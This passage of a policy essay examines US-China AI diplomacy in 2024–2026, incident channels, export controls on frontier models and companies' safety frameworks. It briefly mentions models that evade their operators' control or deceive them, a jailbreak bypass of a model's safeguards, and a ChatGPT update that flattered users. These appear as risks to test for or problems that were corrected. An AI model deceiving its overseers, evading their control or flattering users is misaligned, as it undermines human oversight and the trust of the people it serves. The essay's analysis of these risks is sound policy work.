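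Limited cooperation mostly helps improve safety standards. If American and Chinese testers share methods for finding dangerous abilities in a model, regulators in both countries can require better tests. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* applies the framing to AI in this way, arguing that Washington can work with Beijing on catastrophic risks while still competing vigorously.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

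The Future of Life Institute recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after both governments took part in the Bletchley Park summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

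The two presidents got further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach describes this as a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, but that overstates the commitment, which each government stated in its own account of the meeting. Neither account defined human control or provided a way to check it. A general who has two minutes to decide and approves whatever a machine recommends might satisfy the wording.

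The statement still had some value. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match them. By November China had made one too. The commitment also required little sacrifice, because no government was known to want a machine to make this decision. Rivals that don't trust each other can keep such commitments most easily.

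### Three summits in 2026

Since Lima, the two governments have mostly described their agreements on AI in separate texts or remarks, which do not always match.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same phrase |
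| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for SI incidents | An AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always stay under human control |

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced a label for the whole relationship, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". This suited Beijing, which dislikes "competition" as a description of the relationship. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a more practical motive as well. It interprets Xi's emphasis on strategic stability as an attempt to buy time and forestall new tariffs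 and export controls. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that is hawkish on China, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future contacts would be about managing tensions and limiting risks, which is close to Rudd's idea.

The Beijing meeting produced a plan to hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss guardrails, including protocols to keep non-state actors from misusing the technology, according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*. The talks began in September, about 28 months after the Geneva meeting, as part of trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

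The Washington summit turned these talks into a standing arrangement. The sentences that each government published, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), commit the two sides to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another exchange, and establish a channel for incidents. They do not require companies to test anything or governments to report anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the published text does not define an incident.

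The governments did not settle on a name for AI. The White House said that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, while the Chinese text kept "AI". The disagreement is partly vanity, but an incident channel needs a common understanding of what it covers. An accident with an ordinary drone, for instance, would not involve superintelligence as most specialists use the word.

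CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts it consulted saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### Did the November round take place?

The published wording allowed for an ambitious second meeting. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators in early October. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") listed three subjects. The two governments would try to agree on categories of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would work out which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. They would also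 bring more countries into the discussion. The reporting rules would have been a real advance on the September text, which provided for a telephone line, because they would have required the governments to report incidents.

But neither government seems to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, or any result from one. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported that when a journalist asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the meeting would be and who would attend, the ministry said to ask the department responsible. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the Americans expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, after the Shenzhen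 meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised. Either way, they have published neither a list of incidents to report nor an agreed testing method.

The presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day, in a television interview, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without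 a human involved. The first and broadest version would seem to rule out a missile-defence system that fires on its own because no person could react in time. The last and narrowest would permit that system, along with almost any other autonomous weapon, provided that a person had ordered the operation.

China's account does not precisely support any of the three. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. They also reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but did not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed and Beijing may have seen no reason to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a more specific one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep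 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

For now, Shenzhen is best treated as a statement of intent by one government, which the other has not contradicted. If Beijing confirms it, the understanding will go well beyond Lima, because it will cover conventional weapons, which armies have strong reasons to automate. Covering these weapons will also make it harder to verify. An inspector who examined a drone could not easily tell whether its operator approved each attack, and the operator could change the software afterwards.

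### The rivalry alongside the talks

A Commerce Department rule tightening US controls on Chinese AI took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad, and the rule closes off much of that access. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

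The rule may slow Chinese AI more than anything in the talks. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That slowdown would be neither mutual nor voluntary.

Other moves that month followed the same pattern. A few days before Shenzhen, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (Zeng, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive groups. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the military understanding had "nothing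 to do with competition".

The chip rule and the summit are consistent with managed strategic competition. Campbell and Sullivan expected the two countries to compete hard and talk at the same time, and the summit went ahead despite the rule. It is less clear whether the rule helps or hurts the prospects for a mutual slowdown. A larger American lead could give American companies room to slow down safely. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he named the danger that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But Bessent spoke of keeping the lead and did not suggest using it to allow more caution. The rule also gives China another reason to believe that American talk of shared risk is a way to hold it back. A wider gap could make Beijing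 less willing to slow down, like the trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### How well do channels survive a scare?

A crisis channel should be most useful when relations are at their worst, but the existing ones have a poor record. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. During an AI incident, Beijing might also suspend contact to show its anger, or leave calls unanswered while it decides what to say, when officials may have only minutes to respond.

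There are some reasons to expect an AI channel to work better. An out-of-control AI system could threaten China as much as the United States, in which case Beijing would hurt itself by not answering. And if technical staff reported small incidents to each other every month, answering during a large one would be routine and would look less like a concession. The September text does not yet provide for any such routine exchange.

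The framing has held up better through a change of government. President Trump discarded Biden's domestic AI policy, and the Geneva dialogue lapsed. Yet within two years of taking office, he had set up a similar dialogue and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding on human control broader than the one in Lima, though no treaty obliged him to. Both governments had an interest in avoiding accidents, and the policy did little to hurt Trump's standing with his supporters because he could present it as part of beating China. He had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

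### The pace of development

The most serious complaint about managed competition is that it permits talks and narrow rules without limiting the speed of AI development. The texts of 2024 and 2026 support this complaint. Neither government agrees in them to train smaller models, to wait between generations or to stop if a test goes badly, so both could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as their chips allow.

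The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged the two governments to use the September talks to discuss losing control of AI models and to begin considering how to moderate the speed of development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the summit by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so highly in their competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

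Supporters of the talks reply that the two countries need channels of communication before they can agree on limits. Just before the Washington summit, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) accepted that neither country was ready to slow down, but argued that they still had plenty to talk about. Sheehan had already explained in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) why talks could be useful between governments that distrust each other. He writes that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing will assume that it is doing none. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but over several meetings they can tell whether the other side has thought about the problem and has people working on it. That gives them some evidence about what China might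 do. Sheehan wants each country to make AI safer for its own reasons, and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, would also begin by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement at this stage.

The reply argues persuasively that two governments need a common definition of a serious incident before they can enforce a limit on dangerous models. There is also little sign that the talks have displaced something stronger. Neither president was offering a slowdown in September, so the realistic alternative was probably no talks at all.

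Managed strategic competition is much weaker as a prediction. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty limiting their missiles until 1972, and they had satellites to count them. AI may allow less time, since the window for detecting cheating in Gan's model shrinks as chips accumulate. The AI talks have taken two years to get from a meeting in Geneva to a dialogue with no agreed definition of an incident, so they are not keeping up with the technology.

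The rule against bargaining also makes a mutual slowdown harder to negotiate. Sheehan wants the United States to walk away if China offers more safety only in return for looser chip controls, on the grounds that a country that adopts safety measures as a favour will carry them out badly. Campbell and Sullivan wanted to avoid such trades for a similar reason. This seems right for testing and incident reports, because each side benefits from its own good practice. But a mutual slowdown would require China to accept a ceiling while it is behind, and access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange that Beijing badly wants. If Washington refuses to negotiate over chips, it is hard to see what would persuade China to agree.

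The next steps in the dialogue should make it clearer whether the channels are leading towards limits. Another exchange of views would change little. A written duty to report a loss of control within a fixed number of hours would be more promising, because each side could check the other's reports against its own intelligence and gradually learn how far to trust them. Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would still be a safety standard rather than a slowdown, but a government could adopt them without waiting for its rival, and they would give officials from both countries something specific to check. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

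## National self-interest: redefining leadership and making AI safe in parallel

An incident channel works only if both countries use it, but two other framings give a country reasons for restraint that would apply even if its rival did nothing. One changes what counts as winning, so that a country has less to gain by being first. The other is "AI safety in parallel", proposed by Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, in which the United States and China each make their own AI safer for their own security.

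### What leadership means

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI is a race but still want America to lead in it. By leadership they mean AI that is "genuinely more useful, capable, reliable, and safe". They think this lead is worth having, as in any competitive industry, and that the way to keep it is with chips, data centres and electricity. They also want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of each safety rule, as it does for toxic chemicals, cars and prescription drugs, which few Americans would want approved without testing just to beat China.

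This lowers the 5 in the worked example, which is the payoff to a government that races while its rival holds back. If customers choose between models by cost, speed and reliability, it matters less which country releases the most powerful one first. A technical lead can also be lost quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. And if reliability is part of the lead, time spent finding faults in a model also helps a country compete.

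Arbel and Tokson treat superintelligence separately because they accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous. But they object that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. They compare deploying one now to stockpiling nuclear weapons before working out how to prevent accidental detonation. They think a country gains little from being first with an ordinary model, and that being first with a superintelligent one could be a disaster.

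The economist Diane Coyle would judge a country by how well it uses AI. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Coyle suggests that people mistake the position of the leading companies, which do compete for market share, for that of their home countries. A country gains from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it, and this can be slow. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably.

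Coyle writes mainly for the "middle powers", meaning OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. The arms race framing suggests that their interest in AI lies in choosing a side. Coyle argues that they should instead identify where a foreign supplier could cut them off. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and any national AI infrastructure needs some of them. Governments can reduce the risk of being cut off by supporting open-source models, using public procurement to build up domestic suppliers, and enforcing competition law. Vietnam, for example, backs the national technology company FPT and research on local-language models, while also forming partnerships abroad.

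Some American writers make a similar argument about the United States. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* cites an MIT finding, now more than a year old, that 95 percent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) calls for the benefits of AI to reach "classrooms, battlefields, factories, and start-ups alike". Because that list includes battlefields, a government could accept the whole argument and still rush AI into its weapons. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five races, including the one to AGI, and think America's position is far more precarious in the other four. One of the five is a "race to the bottom", presumably one to avoid, but a reader who learns that the country is in trouble in several races may well decide to hurry in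 all of them.

### Standards without a ceiling

Each of these definitions gives a country some reason to adopt safety standards. A hospital or a bank will be slow to rely on a system that no independent party has tested. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, argues that checking companies' claims is a critical step towards public confidence and wider use. He adds that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He thinks the rules didn't prevent this progress, though he doesn't think they caused it.

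The case for a ceiling on capability is much weaker. Someone who wants AI in factories and hospitals has no obvious reason to object to a more powerful model if it is reliable. Coyle also dismisses talk of superintelligence next year as fanciful industry hype. This view makes winning the race seem much less valuable, because a government that expects no sudden leap need not fear that its rival will make one. But it also removes the main argument for a ceiling. If capabilities did leap, a government that had accepted this view would have no limit in place when it needed one.

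The tax proposal in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* has the same gap. They write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They think ordinary regulation is largely unavailable because people see it as holding back only American firms. They therefore propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers to buy secure products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. The appeal is that safety research would become profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". But a company could then collect the credit and keep training larger models as quickly as before.

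Hawks can accept a redefinition of leadership more easily than most alternatives to the race. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) comes from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and treats China as a serious threat to American values. Drexel still thinks Washington is fixated on a decisive technical lead that neither country is likely to get, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He wants the government to work out what democratic AI should do for citizens, and to stop American companies from helping to build China's surveillance technology. That last step would restrain what American companies sell and to whom, but not how fast they develop AI.

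### Safety in parallel

Sheehan starts from the fact that leading scientists in the United States and China do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. He therefore cares less about whether the two countries adopt the same rules than about whether each gets better at building AI safely. An accident in one country could spread to the other, so each has a selfish interest in the other's competence.

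The two sides would share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting and reducing dangerous abilities. Sheehan's examples of these methods are tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. American researchers have done this technical work for longer, though he thinks some future breakthroughs may come from China. Chinese officials know more about the practical side of registering and testing models. The governments would handle sensitive subjects in their official dialogue, and outside experts could discuss the others in unofficial "Track II" meetings. The proposal doesn't require either side to hand over a model or admit inspectors.

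It doesn't require trust either, because neither country's precautions depend on the other's promises. American companies would test a model for its ability to design pathogens because a pathogen could kill Americans, and they would still have that reason if they learned that China had stopped testing. A country can also try a testing method itself before relying on it. Sheehan hopes talks will build confidence that the other side understands the risks. That would help because a government that understands a danger to itself will probably want to reduce it.

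Some of this sharing could help a rival build more powerful AI, because testing whether a model can do something dangerous may require working out how it would do it. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Where a technical exchange seems too risky, the two sides could share only general approaches to testing.

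If "25 percent safer" means a 25 percent lower chance of disaster, the technique in the example does more good than harm unless the 2 percent gain in capability raises the danger by more than a third. Ten such techniques, each removing a quarter of the remaining risk, would cut the chance of disaster by about 94 percent and raise capability by about 22 percent.

In practice nobody can measure safety this precisely, and a rival that thinks its models have become safer may use the gain to release them sooner or give them more to do. An American official who has to approve an exchange will also find it easier to imagine the 2 percent coming up in a congressional hearing than the 25 percent.

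Sheehan's refusal to trade chips for Chinese safety work makes sense partly because half-hearted safety work would be hard to detect. An outsider can hardly tell whether a testing team is looking hard for faults or avoiding them, whereas customs officers can count chips. Such a trade would also give Beijing a reason to withhold precautions it would otherwise have taken anyway. And if American politicians came to see safety as something China trades, they might ask why the United States was making its own AI safe without getting anything in return.

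### An "AI deal"

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Grace Werner made a more ambitious case from self-interest in their April 2025 AI Frontiers article, *America First Meets Safety First*. They argue that no country can keep advanced AI to itself. Chinese engineers are skilled enough to build it, and export controls can only delay their access to enough chips. Ten times the computing power also gives much less than ten times the performance. If China will have powerful AI anyway, Americans are better off if that AI is safe.

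Brundage and Werner also offer commercial and political reasons. Foreign customers may prefer American products if America leads on safety. The government could pay to repair flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect Americans while showing other countries that they also benefit from American leadership. President Trump prefers deals based on interests to alliances based on values. He had also spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which Brundage and Werner took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. They were right that his administration might talk to Beijing about AI, but the deal they hoped for has not happened.

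Brundage and Werner's plan differs from Sheehan's mainly in what it requires of China. They want commitments that each country can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement but doesn't expect one soon, so he has designed an approach that works without one. It is easier to start than Brundage and Werner's plan, which could limit more.

### The American test in 2026

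Abiri argued in 2025 that national security requires stronger AI regulation, not weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden software flaws on its own, and the White House moved toward stronger regulation by preparing an order on government testing of such models. Sheehan reports that Trump cancelled the signing in May, hours before the ceremony. The president told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". About two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

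Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A new clearinghouse brings officials and companies together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing.

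In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start over attackers, but he doubts the head start will last. Flaws are often easier to find than to fix, since school districts and water plants are slow to install repairs, and other models may soon match the abilities of the tested ones. Vinh Nguyen puts more weight on what officials will learn, because only the companies can see what their newest models do, and the government can't assess dangers without seeing them.

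Ten days after the signing, the administration went much further. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

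Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said that the officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. The company thought that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law.

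According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Anthropic's two models had become available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained what changes or assurances persuaded officials to lift the restrictions.

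### What the security argument restrained

These measures held up releases by two of the world's leading AI companies, which is more than the talks with China had done. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for clearance. Security concerns also prevailed over concerns about China within about two weeks, though the order ended up with only a third of its original review period.

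But the order and the directive restrained only the release of models. Companies could still train their next model while officials examined the last one. A fixed review period delays each release without slowing the pace of improvement. It may help a leader keep its lead, since rivals learn from released products. On this reasoning, the 90-day version was less helpful to China than Trump feared.

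The restrictions still have a commercial cost. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The June directive makes that warning fairly persuasive, because a foreign business that lost a model overnight has good reason to choose one it can download and keep. If reliability is to make American AI attractive, it has to include continued access.

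The order and the directive also addressed a narrow range of dangers. The order's test covers hacking, and the directive restricted people by nationality. These measures make sense if the worry is that an enemy will use American AI, but they would do little about a model that deceives its own American operators. Sheehan would have governments test for such deception too, but when officials discuss AI as a national security issue, they tend to focus on threats they already know, which usually come from a foreign government or a criminal.

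The result is also hard to call a safety standard, because companies and the public need to know what a standard requires. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covered, and The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, both describe the arrangement as de facto licensing. Secrecy also makes it harder to make AI safe in parallel, because Chinese officials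 can't learn from rules they cannot read or be reassured by them.

Officials may not have acted out of fear of the model. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the withdrawal was part of this feud. The evidence is inconclusive, though the later request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern. Even so, a government that can stop a release on security grounds without showing its reasons can also do it for other purposes.

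The legal basis for the practice is weak. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the June order could not have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. The Harvard Law Review finds that export control law does not easily cover what the Commerce Department did, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list in May 2025. A court or a new president could therefore end the practice quickly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. Members of Congress have introduced early bills toward this, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

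### Costs at home, benefits shared

A country that acts only for itself will take a precaution if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Self-interest is therefore enough to justify many safety standards, but it can rule out a slowdown that would leave both the country and its rival better off. The illustrative figures below show what happens when one country adopts each measure.

| Measure | Cost to the country | Benefit to the country | Benefit to its rival |
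|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A long slowdown | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The country gains 1 by testing its models, so it will test them whatever its rival does. It loses 4 by slowing down, so it won't, even though the two countries together would gain 2 if it did. If both slowed down, each would give up 10 and gain 12. The table understates the loss from slowing down alone, since a rival that kept racing might cause the same disaster and would meanwhile pull ahead.

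Redefining leadership could reduce the 10, which is what a country gives up by slowing down, because a country that expects little from being first has less to lose. Doubting that AI will make a sudden leap also lowers the expected gain from being first, but it reduces the 6 as well, because a slowdown then prevents less harm. Expecting more harm raises the 6. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that expect enough harm from losing control will pause whatever their rivals do, so self-interest can in principle support even a slowdown by one country. American officials in 2026 were nowhere near that level of fear, given that the president had thought a 90-day review too long.

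Sheehan concedes much of this. He writes that, depending on how the technology develops, safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and governments would then have to adapt quickly, but he defends it as a place to start. That is reasonable while neither government will accept a limit. But moving quickly to a slowdown would require some way to check that the other country was complying, and neither would learn from exchanges about testing how many chips the other was using or for what. Brundage and Werner's proposal to track computing power would provide some of this information. Each government could begin with the chips on its own territory, and Washington already has a selfish reason to find out where the most advanced ones are, because it can't enforce its export rules otherwise.

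## A race to the top on safety among companies

In a race to the top, companies raise their own safety standards because doing so helps them compete. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, popularised the phrase. Its founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would have to become more careful too. This framing keeps the idea of a race but changes what companies compete on. Safety in parallel depends on what governments do, but a race to the top can begin without any decision by the US or Chinese government.

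### How it is supposed to work

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract talented staff and so push rivals to match them, and that public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. He rejects the idea that a "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

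Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei doesn't say which practices or companies he means, so outsiders can't easily judge how often this works. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

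A race to the top works only if several things go right. The careful company has to stay competitive, or nobody will want to imitate it. Customers, recruits or regulators have to see that it is more careful and care enough to act on it. Rivals have to work out why these groups prefer the careful company. They then have to copy the practice itself, even though it would be easier to announce something with a similar name. The practice also has to be strict enough to address the danger.

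A precaution is unlikely to spread if outsiders can't see it. For example, Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, but the industry copied OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November.

Recruits know more than most customers, but they mainly compare one company with another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, as the mechanism predicts. He left the industry that September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). A company can therefore attract cautious researchers by being more careful than its rivals, even if those researchers don't think it is careful enough.

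Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the gains in safety don't justify the acceleration if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate, as he believes they are, especially since Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent from second place.

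### What customers will pay for

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs a company 3 percent of its revenue and would raise revenue by 5 percent if every customer could see that it worked. If only some customers can see this, the company gains that fraction of the 5 percent, so the safeguard pays for itself only if more than 60 percent of customers can see it (0.6 × 5 = 3). At 40 percent, the company gains 2 percent of revenue and spends 3 percent, a net loss of 1 percent. A trusted outside evaluator who raised the share of customers to 80 percent would turn that loss into a gain of 1 percent, before the evaluator's own costs.

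But once rivals copy the safeguard, customers have no reason to switch, so the extra 5 percent disappears while the cost remains. Even if every customer could see the safeguard, it would pay for itself over five years only if rivals took more than three years to copy it. A company that wants its rivals to copy it quickly would therefore be giving up the commercial benefit, and may need a motive besides profit. Once every company has adopted the safeguard, though, it can be quite stable, because a company that dropped it would save 3 percent but lose 5 percent if its customers noticed.

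Customers are good at noticing unreliability because they suffer from it themselves. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, OpenAI withdrew it within days. But most of the people an engineered pathogen might kill are not customers of the company whose model helped design it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, the filters cut the success rate of such tricks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but running the model with them took about 24 percent more computing power. A bank that uses Claude to summarise contracts helps pay for that computing power, but is no safer from a pandemic than a bank that uses a rival's model.

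Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they do to outsiders. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei argues that regulation should not weaken this liability, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. One reason is that no company can pay more than it is worth. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer anyway, the developer has no further financial reason to make it less severe.

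### Safety frameworks

The best-known example of a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025.

Imitation is only one possible explanation. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies and suggested tying safeguards to a model's abilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies may also have arrived at similar ideas because their researchers read the same papers and talked to the same outside experts.

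The dates alone don't show which explanation is right. Imitation would be more likely if a company copied details that no government had requested, or if Anthropic's closest competitors for researchers published before the other companies did. The order of publication roughly fits imitation, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published long before the Seoul deadline. Meta published in the month of the deadline, which looks more like outside pressure. Internal documents, or testimony from the people who wrote the frameworks, would be better evidence than copied details or publication order.

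Companies can also weaken their safety commitments in response to each other. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version drops the unconditional promise to pause, and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. However, the new policy adds regular public risk reports, which help outsiders see what the company is doing.

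Anthropic concluded that a company that held back while its rivals raced would get the 0 in the earlier worked example, and that the world would also be less safe. Anthropic may be right, but the promise to pause was the most demanding one in the 2023 policy, and a race to the top would have to spread promises of that kind to slow anyone down. After more than two years of competition, Anthropic's rivals had not matched the promise closely enough for Anthropic to keep it.

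### Amodei's call to slow down

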